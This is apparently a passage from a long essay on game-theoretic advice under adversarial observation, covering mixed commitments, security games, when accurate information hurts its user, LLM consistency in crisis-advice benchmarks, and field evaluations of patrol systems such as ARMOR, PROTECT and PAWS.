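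If the user visibly commits to keeping its patrols back, the rival stands down and the user gets a payoff of 2. The user can do better by patrolling at random on slightly under half of all nights. At 49%, the rival averages 0.51 by standing down and 0.49 by mobilising, so it stands down, and the user averages 2.49. The limit is 2.5, at an even split, where the rival is indifferent and is assumed by convention to do what the user prefers. This requires the rival to know the odds but not each night's plan. If it knew the plan, it would mobilise on exactly the nights with patrols, and the user could get no more than 2.

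An announcement alone would not work, as Conitzer notes of the same game. The rival can foresee that once it has stood down, the user gains by patrolling after all. A response-blind adviser does harm here, because every night it forecasts a quiet border, it will recommend breaking the commitment that keeps the border quiet.

The even split is also fragile, because the user gets 0.5 if the indifferent rival mobilises instead. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this fragility is normal for mixed commitments. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. Either that commitment involves no randomising and the follower has only one best reply, or it is a mix and the follower has another, equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games don't have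 this problem, because replies that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader.

If the user patrols on 49% of nights, the rival again strictly prefers not to mobilise, but only by 0.02, which a careless rival might not notice. If the user patrols on 30% of nights, the user's average payoff drops to 2.3, but the rival loses 0.4 by mobilising. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that plan for a follower whose replies are only nearly optimal, but say these methods do not scale.

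### Guards who may or may not be seen

Often the user does not know whether the adversary is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues studied this problem in security games, where a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks one target to attack. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets differently. The defender must choose between the Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that the attacker has seen the odds that each target is guarded, and a Nash strategy, which assumes that the attacker has not.

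A defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker knows it, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy, which is optimal against an attacker who has observed it, is provably also a Nash strategy, which suits an attacker who has not. The proof starts by supposing that a Stackelberg plan gives the attacker a higher expected payoff than the defender could have held it to. The defender could then switch to the plan that minimizes the attacker's payoff and reduce coverage of the targets the attacker favoured under the original plan, just enough that it still prefers them. Those targets would still be better guarded than before, so the original plan could not have been optimal. Police checkpoints that each cover one airport road meet the condition, but air marshals do not, because a marshal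 who flies out also has to fly back.

When the condition fails, the defender's payoff can depend heavily on whether the attacker can observe its strategy. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard covers either A and B together or C and D together. An attack on A gives the defender 10 with the guard there and 9 without, while an attack on B gives it −2 with the guard and −3 without. The attacker gets 2 at A with the guard and 5 without, 3 at B with the guard and 4 without, and at most 1 at C or D. If the attacker can't observe the strategy, the defender has no reason to leave A and B, since nobody will attack C or D. The attacker then strikes B, and the defender gets −2. If the attacker can observe the strategy, the defender leaves A and B unguarded half the time, which makes A as attractive as B, and averages 9.5 from an attack on A.

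If nobody is watching and the attack comes at B anyway, the defender loses only 0.5 more by guarding half the time. If the attacker is watching, the defender gains 11.5 by doing so. With these payoffs, the open plan is better if the chance of observation is above 1 in 24.

To measure how often the two strategies differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings, all with 10 targets and whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. With one attack and guards who each cover one target, the strategies never differed, as the theorem implies. With guards tied to groups of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of available groups grew.

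With two or three simultaneous attacks, the strategies differed in many more games, across a wide range of settings. One of the paper's examples has three targets, one guard and two attacks. The defender loses 11 if the attackers hit the first target unguarded and 10 if they hit it guarded. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 without a guard and nothing with one. An unseen guard can limit the damage but can't deter attacks, so it is wasted on the first target. In equilibrium it always stands at one of the others, and the defender's losses average 12.5. If the attackers can watch the defender, the defender puts the guard on the first target two-thirds of the time. This deters them from attacking it, so both attacks go to the other targets and the losses average 5.

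These percentages come from randomly generated payoffs and may not apply to real conflicts. They also measure only how often the strategies differ, not how much a defender loses by choosing the wrong one.

For the cases in between, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker observes the defender's odds with some fixed probability and the defender never learns whether the attacker saw them. This is the Stackelberg game when the probability is 1 and the ordinary simultaneous game when it is 0. A strategy that is best in both games remains an equilibrium strategy at every probability in between. If no such strategy exists, the solution may differ from those of both games, and Korzhyk and colleagues leave finding a fast method to later work.

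### What decides the matter

In that model, an uninformed attacker works out what a sensible defender would do rather than falling back on a habit, so in the convoy example "always north" would fail even at *q* = 0. The threshold of 0.37 holds only for an ambusher who either knows the rule or does not think about it at all. An attacker who has seen the odds needs to know only its own payoffs to respond well. One who has not seen them can still reason its way to a good response, but must also know the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice. An adviser may therefore gain more by keeping its user's priorities secret than by hiding its recommendations.

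An adversary usually sees only a sample of past moves. Suppose the rival at the border counts patrols for 21 nights and mobilises if it has seen them on more than half. If the user's true rate is 49%, the rival correctly judges it to be below half only 54% of the time, and the user can expect a payoff of about 1.56 a night afterwards, instead of the 2.49 it would get if the rival always judged correctly. At a rate of 30%, the rival is right 97% of the time and the user can expect 2.25. The 49% commitment would be better if the rival knew the true rate, but it is worse when the rival has only 21 nights of observations. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines this problem of finite play and includes an example in which the power of commitment vanishes.

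Economists disagree about whether committing first still helps a leader when the follower observes the commitment imperfectly. Bagwell argued in 1995 that a leader committed to a single action may lose its advantage if the follower observes that action with even slight noise. Later authors replied that leaders who commit to mixed strategies keep the advantage. Kerschbamer argues that commitment retains its value as long as the follower benefits from information about the leader's move, which is likely in real applications.

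Repeating the advice helps an ambusher who is watching, but it also gives the adviser time to notice a response. Over 30 days, the 4/9 mix secures about 133 for the convoy. "Always north" yields 7 a day until the ambusher catches on and nothing afterward, so it does better only if it goes unnoticed for at least 20 days. The adviser could instead recommend north until the ambusher seems to have moved, then switch to the mix. One ambush in the north is weak evidence of a move, because the ambusher's old habit produced one on 30% of days. Three in a row would be stronger evidence, since under that habit they would happen less than 3% of the time.

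An adversary's knowledge of the advice matters only if the adversary can act on it. If the ambusher needs two days to move its team, a draw that leaks in the morning does no harm, although a leaked rule still does. If its only weapon is a fixed minefield, the response-blind forecast stays correct while the mines are there. Xu and colleagues point out that in many patrol models an attack takes time, so even an attacker who can see where the guards are may not finish before they return. In their own model the attack is instantaneous, which is why a single leaked fact does so much damage.

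Whether the user should hide the rule or show it depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict. In the convoy game, the commander need not care if the right odds leak and should focus on keeping the morning's draw secret. At the border, the user wants its rival to know the odds, and good advice would include a way for the rival to check them.

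## Can accurate advice leave its user worse off?

An adviser can harm its user with information that is true and stays true. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two firms that make the same product. The firms earn equal profits when neither sees the other's output before setting its own, but the second firm earns less if it sees the first firm's output before choosing.

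Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If neither can see the other's choice, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's choice, the first makes 6 units and earns 18, while the second's best response is to make 3 units and earn 9. Promising to ignore the information would not help the second firm. Once the first has made 6 units, the second would earn 8 by making 4 units instead of 9 by making 3, so the first has no reason to believe the promise.

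### Why more information can hurt

The statistician David Blackwell proved that better information cannot lower the best result a person deciding alone can expect. In a game, the other players may change their behavior because they know that one player has better information, and their reaction can hurt that player more than the information helps.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) wrote that for someone facing a threat, complete information is "not invariably an advantage". In one example, a driver who ignores a policeman's signal after clearly seeing it will get a ticket. A driver who never looks may get away with taking the right of way, because the policeman thinks him merely stupid and has little reason to stop work and fine him. In *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) argues that the book's emphasis on information and commitment decisively influenced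 later game theory.

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, explain that in a two-player zero-sum game where both sides start from the same beliefs, a player never does worse in equilibrium when her own information improves or her opponent's gets worse. A convoy therefore cannot end up worse off by privately learning more about an ambusher whose interests are exactly opposed to its own. "Improves" here means that the player could recreate her old signal by adding noise to the new one. Bertschinger and colleagues measure information in bits, and prove that almost any game then allows some change that gives a player more bits but a lower payoff. A signal can carry more bits in total but fewer about the things that matter.

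In other games, a fact can hurt everyone who learns it. In an example from *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two players guess a hidden colour. They get $2 each if they make the same guess. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If the colour is equally likely to be red or black and neither player knows it, they do best by picking different colours, for an average of $3 each. If somebody tells them both the colour, they both guess correctly and get $2 each.

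### Private and public advice

Mattsson and colleagues call the user the defender and the adversary the attacker. In one of their zero-sum games, a treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and each player searches one place. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both find it or both miss it, each gets ½.

Without advice, each side averages ½. If an adviser privately tells the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it and the attacker finds it half the time, so the defender averages ¾. If both sides hear the advice, both go to the right place and the defender averages ½ again.

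A leak therefore removes only the advantage that the advice gave the defender. If the attacker overhears the advice with probability *r*, the defender averages ¾ − *r*/4, which is never worse than having no adviser. The convoy had more to lose, because its leaked recommendation revealed where the convoy would be.

An adviser can sometimes help only one side even when speaking publicly. Another of Mattsson and colleagues' games has four equally likely states. In states A and B, only the defender's choice matters, and a defender who knows the state gets 1. In states C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and an attacker who knows the state holds the defender to 0. A player who does not know the state can only guess, so without advice the defender averages ½. If the adviser publishes everything, the defender gets 1 in A and B and 0 in C and D, so the average is still ½.

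If the adviser announces A or B when they occur but does not distinguish C from D, the defender gets 1 in the first two states and ½ in the others, for an average of ¾. Private advice would do no better. The adviser has no reason to break this policy, because announcing C or D would cut the defender's payoff to 0. A chatbot that truthfully answered any question from anyone would lose this advantage. But Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best such policy is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

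### An adviser that the attacker expects

Outside zero-sum games, even a competent, loyal and completely private adviser can hurt the defender. The next game has two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
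| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an adviser, half of all guesses would be wrong, so the defender declines to guess. The attacker expects this and plays R, which gives the defender 3. Now suppose an adviser knows the state and can tell the defender privately. A correct guess gives the defender 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the adviser always reveals the state. The attacker can foresee this without intercepting the advice, and plays L. The defender guesses correctly but gets only 2, while the attacker gets 1 with or without the adviser.

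Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to this kind of comparison because it sets the equilibrium of one game beside that of another. If both situations belong to one larger game, he showed, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot end up worse off. In the guessing game, this means separating what the defender has from what the attacker believes it has:

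| Defender's payoff | Attacker believes there is no adviser | Attacker believes there is an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 3 | 1 |
| Adviser | 4 | 2 |

Having the adviser raises the defender's payoff by 1, whatever the attacker believes. The attacker's belief that the defender has an adviser lowers that payoff by 2, whether or not the belief is true. Neyman's result and Mattsson and colleagues' example are therefore compatible. The defender does best when it has an adviser the attacker doesn't know about, and worst when it has none but the attacker thinks it does. An army that announces a new decision-support system is harmed by the attacker's belief whether or not the software works.

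Just having cheap access to information can also leave a player worse off. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes games in which one player can pay for a chance to see the other's move. In one of them, the buyer does worse as the information gets cheaper, because the other player switches to a safe move to avoid being exploited. The buyer would prefer to commit to ignoring what it learns.

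### When silence reveals weakness

Public advice can do much more damage. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The adviser knows which and can publish proof. The attacker then chooses how hard to strike. The defender's payoff is again listed first.

| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
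|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stay at home | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker averages 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying at home, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

With the adviser, a strong defender gains from disclosure because the attacker doesn't attack after seeing proof of strength, which raises the defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker knows that the adviser would publish such proof if it existed. When none appears, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender now gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5, even though the adviser has published nothing false and nothing about a weak defender.

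A better model of the attacker would not help in either game. An adviser could predict the attacker's reasoning perfectly and still disclose, because disclosure is the best choice once it knows the state. A response-aware adviser that compares rules for giving advice would find that "never disclose" beats "disclose when it helps", but this assumes the attacker believes the adviser will follow the rule.

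The strong defender in this game can prove its strength without losing anything. In war, the proof may show an enemy how to get around a defence. If disclosure lowers a strong defender's payoff by more than 1, the defender does better to stay silent and accept a minor attack than to deter it. Silence then no longer reveals weakness, so a weak defender avoids the major attack.

### Committing to silence

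Mattsson and colleagues point out that an adviser would restore the original payoffs, 3 in the guessing game and 2 in the game of strength, if it could commit in advance to revealing nothing. This works only if the attacker knows about the commitment and believes it.

An adviser that can commit to revealing the truth only some of the time can serve the defender better than complete silence or no adviser. In the guessing game, suppose the adviser commits to revealing the state on a random 40% of occasions, and the attacker knows the rate but not the occasions. The attacker still prefers R, and the defender averages 3.4. In the game of strength, the adviser could commit to publishing proof on 60% of the occasions when the defender is strong. If the adviser was silent, the attacker would then infer a 71% chance that the defender was weak, just short of the 75% at which a major attack becomes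 worthwhile. The defender would average 2.3.

Promises alone will not bind it, for the same reason that the second firm could not promise to ignore its rival's output. One remedy is to remove the means of breaking the promise. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. Because voters must vote in secret, they can't prove how they voted, so anyone who threatens them can't tell whether the threat worked. If the adviser in the game of strength could make claims but not prove them, it would have reason to call every defender strong. The attacker would therefore ignore its claims and make a minor attack.

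The user can also withhold information from the adviser. A commander could exclude readiness reports from the system and let an outside inspector confirm this, though the adviser would then be less useful for planning supplies or repairs. Schelling describes companies that give trade secrets to a statistical bureau, which must destroy the individual figures after calculating the totals. A similar arrangement might let an adviser use sensitive data without keeping anything it could later disclose. However, such commitments are harder to trust with software, because a user can quickly change an adviser's rules.

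### A limit on public advice

Mattsson and colleagues also study players who know all the payoffs but may be unable to calculate their best strategies. Their main theorem concerns zero-sum games without accidental ties among the payoffs. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as every problem in a class called DET, which includes solving systems of linear equations with a single solution. Under these conditions, an AI cannot do all of the following:

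- give the defender enough information to calculate its optimal strategy in every game;
- leave the attacker unable to calculate its own optimal strategy in at least one game;
- give both sides the same advice, along with everything needed to interpret it.

The proof shows how an attacker can compute its own optimal strategy from the defender's. Given the defender's optimal mix, the attacker finds which of its own actions tie for best against it. The attacker's optimal mix uses only these actions, in proportions that make all the actions in the defender's mix equally good for the defender. These conditions give a set of linear equations with one solution. In the convoy game, an ambusher who learns that the convoy goes north with probability 4/9 would choose the probability *s* of covering the south road that makes both roads equally good for the convoy. The north road yields 10*s* and the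 south road 8(1 − *s*), so *s* is also 4/9.

An ambusher could solve a game with two roads without help, so the theorem only matters in practice for much larger games. Even there, the obstacle it assumes is modest, because standard methods solve zero-sum games in a time that grows manageably with the size of the payoff table. The theorem matters if some of these games can't be solved much faster by dividing the work among many processors, which computer scientists suspect but have not proved.

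A second version of the result uses a problem that may be much harder. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, left and right, and an attacker strikes one target with a force equal to half the guards' total strength. The stronger force wins. A tie on the left is decided at random, while a tie on the right goes to the defender. If the guards can be split into two groups of equal strength, the attacker should strike the left target two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, it should strike each target half the time. Checking whether an even split exists can be very hard when there are many guards, but the defender's optimal plan shows whether there is one, because it uses an even split whenever possible.

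The optimal mix still secures the defender at least the value of the game, so the theorem does not imply that a defender loses by following public advice. But the defender does lose the chance to profit from an attacker's mistakes. When the ambusher covered the south road 70% of the time, the convoy could gain 7 by always going north. Once the ambusher has learned its own best odds from public advice, no convoy can average more than 4.44.

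### Two sides with the same model

When two armies query the same commercial model, its advice is nearly public, but only if they ask similar questions and get similar answers. An enemy will rarely know the user's exact prompt or have the user's classified data. How much the model's answers vary is easier to measure.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose among fixed options in 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy. Each model saw each prompt five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, the models chose the same option all five times for 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. The figure was 65% for arms control, 63% for stopping another state's nuclear program, and 99% for whether to seek nuclear weapons, which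 the models almost always advised against.

At least four answers agreed on 67% of the escalation prompts, and at least three on 85% or more, so two answers picked at random would match roughly two-thirds of the time. An enemy with the user's exact prompt could therefore learn a good deal from a single query, and could repeat the query to learn how often the model gives each answer.

For 24% of escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. This variation is a poor substitute for a mixed strategy, because nothing makes the model choose each option with the probability the game requires. Jensen and colleagues caution that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested.

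Free-form advice seems to vary more. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models, all now old, to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers at a time and compared them using a score designed to detect differences in meaning rather than wording. All five models gave substantially different recommendations from one run to the next. For most of them, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. This sensitivity to wording gives some protection against an enemy who has the model but not the prompt.

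The details of a model's advice may vary while its general direction stays predictable. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested models on seven common business dilemmas. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly favoured making a product distinctive over competing on a standard one, and helping workers over replacing them. Levina writes that across thousands of simulations, the models chose the same fashionable strategies "almost uniformly". A competitor could plan for such advice without seeing the prompt.

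The enemy may not need the same model to predict the advice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that different models often produced the same ideas, and sometimes the same phrases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity arises because the answers share a topic. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original test for convergence. But the original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity.

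When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. If strategic advice is similarly uniform, an enemy can prepare for the most common recommendation without knowing which model the user has. The user could ask for less obvious plans, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Neither study tested military advice.

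### Would real attackers behave this way?

In both games where the adviser hurts the defender, the harm depends on the attacker drawing the right conclusion from the adviser's presence. In the guessing game, an attacker who overlooks the adviser keeps playing R, and the defender gets 4 instead of 2. The adviser is therefore worth having in that game if attackers overlook it more than half the time.

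In the game of strength, a much smaller share of perceptive attackers is enough to make the adviser a liability. If a fraction *n* of attackers infer nothing from silence, the defender averages 6*n* − 3.5, which exceeds the original payoff of 2 only if *n* is above 11/12. The threshold is this high because a weak defender loses so much in a major attack.

Bertschinger and colleagues also studied imperfect players, who make better choices more often than worse ones. In their simulations, a follower saw the leader's move through a noisy channel. Making the channel slightly less noisy could help or hurt either player, depending on how noisy it was to begin with.

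Mattsson and colleagues assume that both sides start with the same beliefs, and leave differing beliefs to future work. The assumption matters a great deal in the game of strength. Suppose the defender is actually strong half the time, but the attacker starts out 80% sure that it is weak. Without an adviser, the attacker always launches a major attack and the defender averages −5. An adviser that publishes proof of strength raises this average to −3.5. If the attacker instead starts out 80% sure that the defender is strong, it does not attack, and the defender averages 3 without an adviser. Adding the same adviser lowers this average to −3.5. Public disclosure is therefore most useful against an enemy who underestimates the user.

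Restricting access to the adviser would help in some games but not others. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers already release some new models only to approved customers at first. In the treasure game, this would restore the private channel and its payoff of ¾, as long as attackers could not get approval by posing as defenders. In the guessing game it would not help, because the harm comes from the attacker knowing that the defender has an adviser, and a published list of approved customers would confirm this. In the game of strength, keeping the report private would not help if a strong defender could show the proof to the attacker, who would then again interpret silence as weakness.

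Repeated contact can make silence credible without any formal commitment. Suppose the guessing game is played repeatedly, and the attacker plays R until it sees a correct guess, then L forever. Revealing the state once raises the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 in that round but lowers it to 2 in every later round. If each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, the adviser does at least as well by staying silent. In the game of strength, if the defender's strength is drawn at random each round, breaking the silence gains 1 in that round but loses an average of 5.5 in every later round, so a 16% chance of another round is enough to make silence the better choice.

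These arrangements work only if the attacker can tell afterwards that the adviser has broken its silence, and if neither side knows which round will be the last. In a known final round of the guessing game, the adviser has no future payoff to protect, so it will reveal the state. The attacker expects this and plays L in the final round regardless of what happened in the previous one, so the adviser has no reason to stay silent in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

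## What have game-theoretic patrol advisers shown in the field?

Since 2007, several American security agencies have taken patrol advice from software designed on the assumption that an attacker is watching. The first program, ARMOR, advised the police at Los Angeles International Airport on where to put vehicle checkpoints and when to send dog teams through the terminals. The police had previously run one checkpoint a day in a repeating order, so anyone who recorded the order could predict which road they would check the next day. ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game with the police as leader. It calculates the best probabilities for them to commit to, then uses those probabilities to draw each day's schedule at random. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010) that publicity does not harm such a system. ARMOR received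 plenty of publicity, including coverage in *Newsweek*.

Three related systems followed. The Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in 2009 to choose which flights get armed marshals. The Coast Guard introduced PROTECT in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. PAWS plans patrols against poachers, and rangers in Uganda carried out its main tests.

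Most of what is known about these deployments comes from accounts that are several years old. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) reported that the airport police had used ARMOR for ten years and that the air marshals were still using IRIS. They also reported that developers were building PAWS into SMART, a record-keeping tool that more than 800 protected areas had adopted. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist who worked on all four systems, co-authored most of the published evaluations.

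### From target values to a patrol

PROTECT starts from the value of each target. In Boston, a firm of risk analysts estimated these values from the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack could cause (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013, *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*). The designers treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity, though they knew this might be wrong. For example, an attacker might welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

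The next step is to list the possible patrols. The designers first let a boat travel from any target to almost any other, but this would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and it looked like micromanagement of the crews. So they grouped nearby targets into patrol areas. In each area, a crew can pass by or do a longer check, which has a better chance of catching an attacker. The program lists every loop that leaves the base and returns within the time limit. It merges loops that visit the same areas with equally thorough checks, and drops any loop that is no better than another at any target and worse at some.

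The program also needs a model of the attacker. ARMOR and IRIS assumed an attacker who always picks the best target. PROTECT uses a quantal response model, in which the attacker usually picks good targets but sometimes makes mistakes, with large mistakes less likely than small ones. The probability of an attack on target *i* is proportional to *e*^(λ*Uᵢ*), where *Uᵢ* is the attacker's expected payoff there and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target.

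Suppose a port has one patrol boat, a ferry terminal worth 4 and a fuel dock worth 2. An attacker gains the value of the target they attack if the boat is at the other one, and nothing if the boat is at the target. If the boat divides its time equally, an attack yields 2 on average at the terminal and 1 at the dock. An attacker with λ = 0 picks a target at random, so they choose the terminal 50% of the time. This rises to 62% at λ = 0.5, 82% at λ = 1.5 and 98% at λ = 4.

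The boat should spend two-thirds of its time at the terminal against a perfect attacker, which makes the two targets equally attractive, and about 70% against an attacker with λ = 1.5. The extra time helps because it reduces the expected loss at the terminal twice as fast as it raises the loss at the dock, and this attacker shifts only gradually toward the dock.

An and colleagues chose λ for Boston without using records of real attacks. They found that, with the Boston payoffs, a λ of 0.5 made the attacker's choices almost random and 4 made them almost perfect. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behavior advised them to allow for a broad range, and they chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result between those limits.

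Once it has the odds, the program draws the patrols and their starting hours. In one sample schedule, the boat leaves at 3 pm on the first day and 3 am on the second, and covers different areas or makes different checks each time. Officers can accept the schedule or add constraints and run the program again. One user suspected a fault because no patrol had started at 4 am or 4 pm in 60 days. But with one random starting hour a day, about two of the 24 hours should be unused after 60 days. Filling such gaps by hand would make the patrols easier to predict.

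### The Los Angeles rail trial

Fare evasion is far more common than terrorism, so a schedule for ticket inspectors can be tested in weeks. Perrault and colleagues recall that in the first attempt in Los Angeles, late trains and medical emergencies repeatedly kept officers from following their schedules. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* describes how Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues redesigned the system so that an officer who had fallen behind could get a new plan by smartphone.

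In simulations of fare inspection, riders knew how often they would be checked and bought a ticket only if it cost less than the expected fine. About 11% evaded the fare when officers kept exactly to a preset schedule. With a 5% chance of delay, and officers who abandoned the schedule after the first delay, 74% did. An adviser can therefore predict the adversary's response correctly and still fail because its user can't carry out the plan.

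The field trial ran on the Blue Line for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Teams of two officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and schedules generated by picking each move with equal probability on the other 10. The officers were not told which type of schedule they were following.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniformly random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
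| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures, including arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |

The differences were statistically significant, and they may understate the advantage of the game-theoretic schedules. Officers could overrule a schedule that seemed to be wasting their time. They did so on eight of the 10 random days and on none of the game-theoretic days, so their own judgment helped the random schedules.

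Yet officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked under both kinds of schedule. The program's schedules led to more captures because officers checked more people, which happened because the program used ridership figures to send them to busy trains and stations. An adviser that doesn't model how riders respond could do that too. Delle Fave and colleagues ask whether officers posted permanently at the busiest places would have done as well or better, but they had no time to test it. They expected riders to learn where such officers stood and evade fares elsewhere.

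Equal-probability schedules are also a weak baseline. *Who Let the Guards Out* (Lang, Štěpánek and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard in a corridor who steps forward or back at random at every intersection. With nine intersections, the guard takes 100 steps on average to reach the far end, while a guard walking straight takes 10. Some of the advantage of game-theoretic schedules over equal-probability ones may therefore come from wasting less of the officers' time.

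The trial was too short to measure how riders adapt. Officers patrolled for at most two hours a day, so riders had little chance to learn the patrol odds. The best odds guarantee a minimum result against any rider, informed or not, and Delle Fave and colleagues therefore regard the trial as a test of that minimum. They proposed a controlled experiment of perhaps a year to see how riders react, but noted that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily work.

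### Snares in high-risk areas

Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park covers almost 4,000 square kilometres, and at one point 60 rangers patrolled it. PAWS divides a park into squares one kilometre wide and uses past patrols, animal numbers, the slope of the ground and other features to predict the risk of poaching in each square. It then plans routes that start and end at a patrol post.

Perrault and colleagues describe two tests of the predictions in another Ugandan park, Queen Elizabeth. In the first, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the model had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In the second, rangers visited 27 areas over eight months and found about ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in areas with a high predicted threat as in areas with a low one.

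Counting snares per kilometre patrolled matters because rangers don't search everywhere equally hard. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports a five-month test at Murchison Falls in which rangers found the most poaching in the areas rated high-risk. The rangers did not know the ratings, but they still put more effort into those areas than into the low-risk ones, which could explain part of the difference in how much poaching they found.

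A tenfold difference is good evidence that the model can predict where poachers set snares, but not of how they respond when rangers follow its advice. Rangers had rarely visited the hotspots in the first test, or any of the areas in the Murchison Falls test, so most of the poachers there had little reason to avoid those places. Likewise, the convoy's record of ambushes was accurate until the convoy acted on it. To learn whether PAWS could stay accurate as poachers adapted, rangers would have to patrol the hotspots long enough for poachers to notice, then check whether the model's new predictions were still right.

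Perrault and colleagues describe a PAWS planner that maximises the expected number of snares rangers find. A poacher who stays at home because of the patrols leaves no snare to find, so this objective does not count deterrence. The plan that best protects animals may therefore differ from the one that finds the most snares.

### Patrol patterns in Boston and seizures in Los Angeles

An and colleagues published charts of U.S. Coast Guard patrols in Boston before and after PROTECT, with the scale blurred for security. Before PROTECT, visits rose sharply on one day of the week and fell on another, and the most valuable areas did not consistently get the most visits. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and the ranking of areas stayed much the same from day to day. The Coast Guard credits the system with eliminating the earlier patterns.

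The charts are direct evidence that the patrols no longer followed one pattern an attacker could have used. They don't rule out other patterns, such as a habit of visiting two areas in the same order, and they include no data on how attackers responded. The Coast Guard also asked a team of mock attackers to assess the port as someone with ties to al-Qaeda might. The team judged that the patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT was introduced, but its members were Coast Guard assessors imagining how a terrorist would react.

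Crews had documented no illicit activity in the port before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, although the Coast Guard had added no boats. The mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so PROTECT's schedule may not explain the whole increase. The increase could mean that patrols were detecting a larger share of the same activity or that there was more of it, and successful deterrence would have reduced the number of reports.

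The airport evidence is even weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, and one vehicle stop yielded 22 guns. Perrault and colleagues report that police also noticed an increase in gun and drug seizures after the airport adopted ARMOR. However, a larger security budget had allowed the airport to run several checkpoints instead of one, which would probably have raised seizures under any schedule. Three of the seven stops led to no arrest, so finding a gun in a car did not prove that someone was planning an attack. Taylor and colleagues call the figures encouraging but "not conclusive".

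Perrault and colleagues report only that the Transportation Security Administration independently evaluated IRIS, which schedules air marshals, and found it useful. More detailed results would be valuable, since air marshals' schedules are among those where it can matter whether attackers have learned the odds that a flight is guarded.

### Deterrence and displacement

Taylor and colleagues see the lack of an effective measure of deterrence as a weakness in the case for ARMOR. Counting deterred attacks requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without it. They suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other means at the same airport, but the police considered those figures too sensitive to share with researchers.

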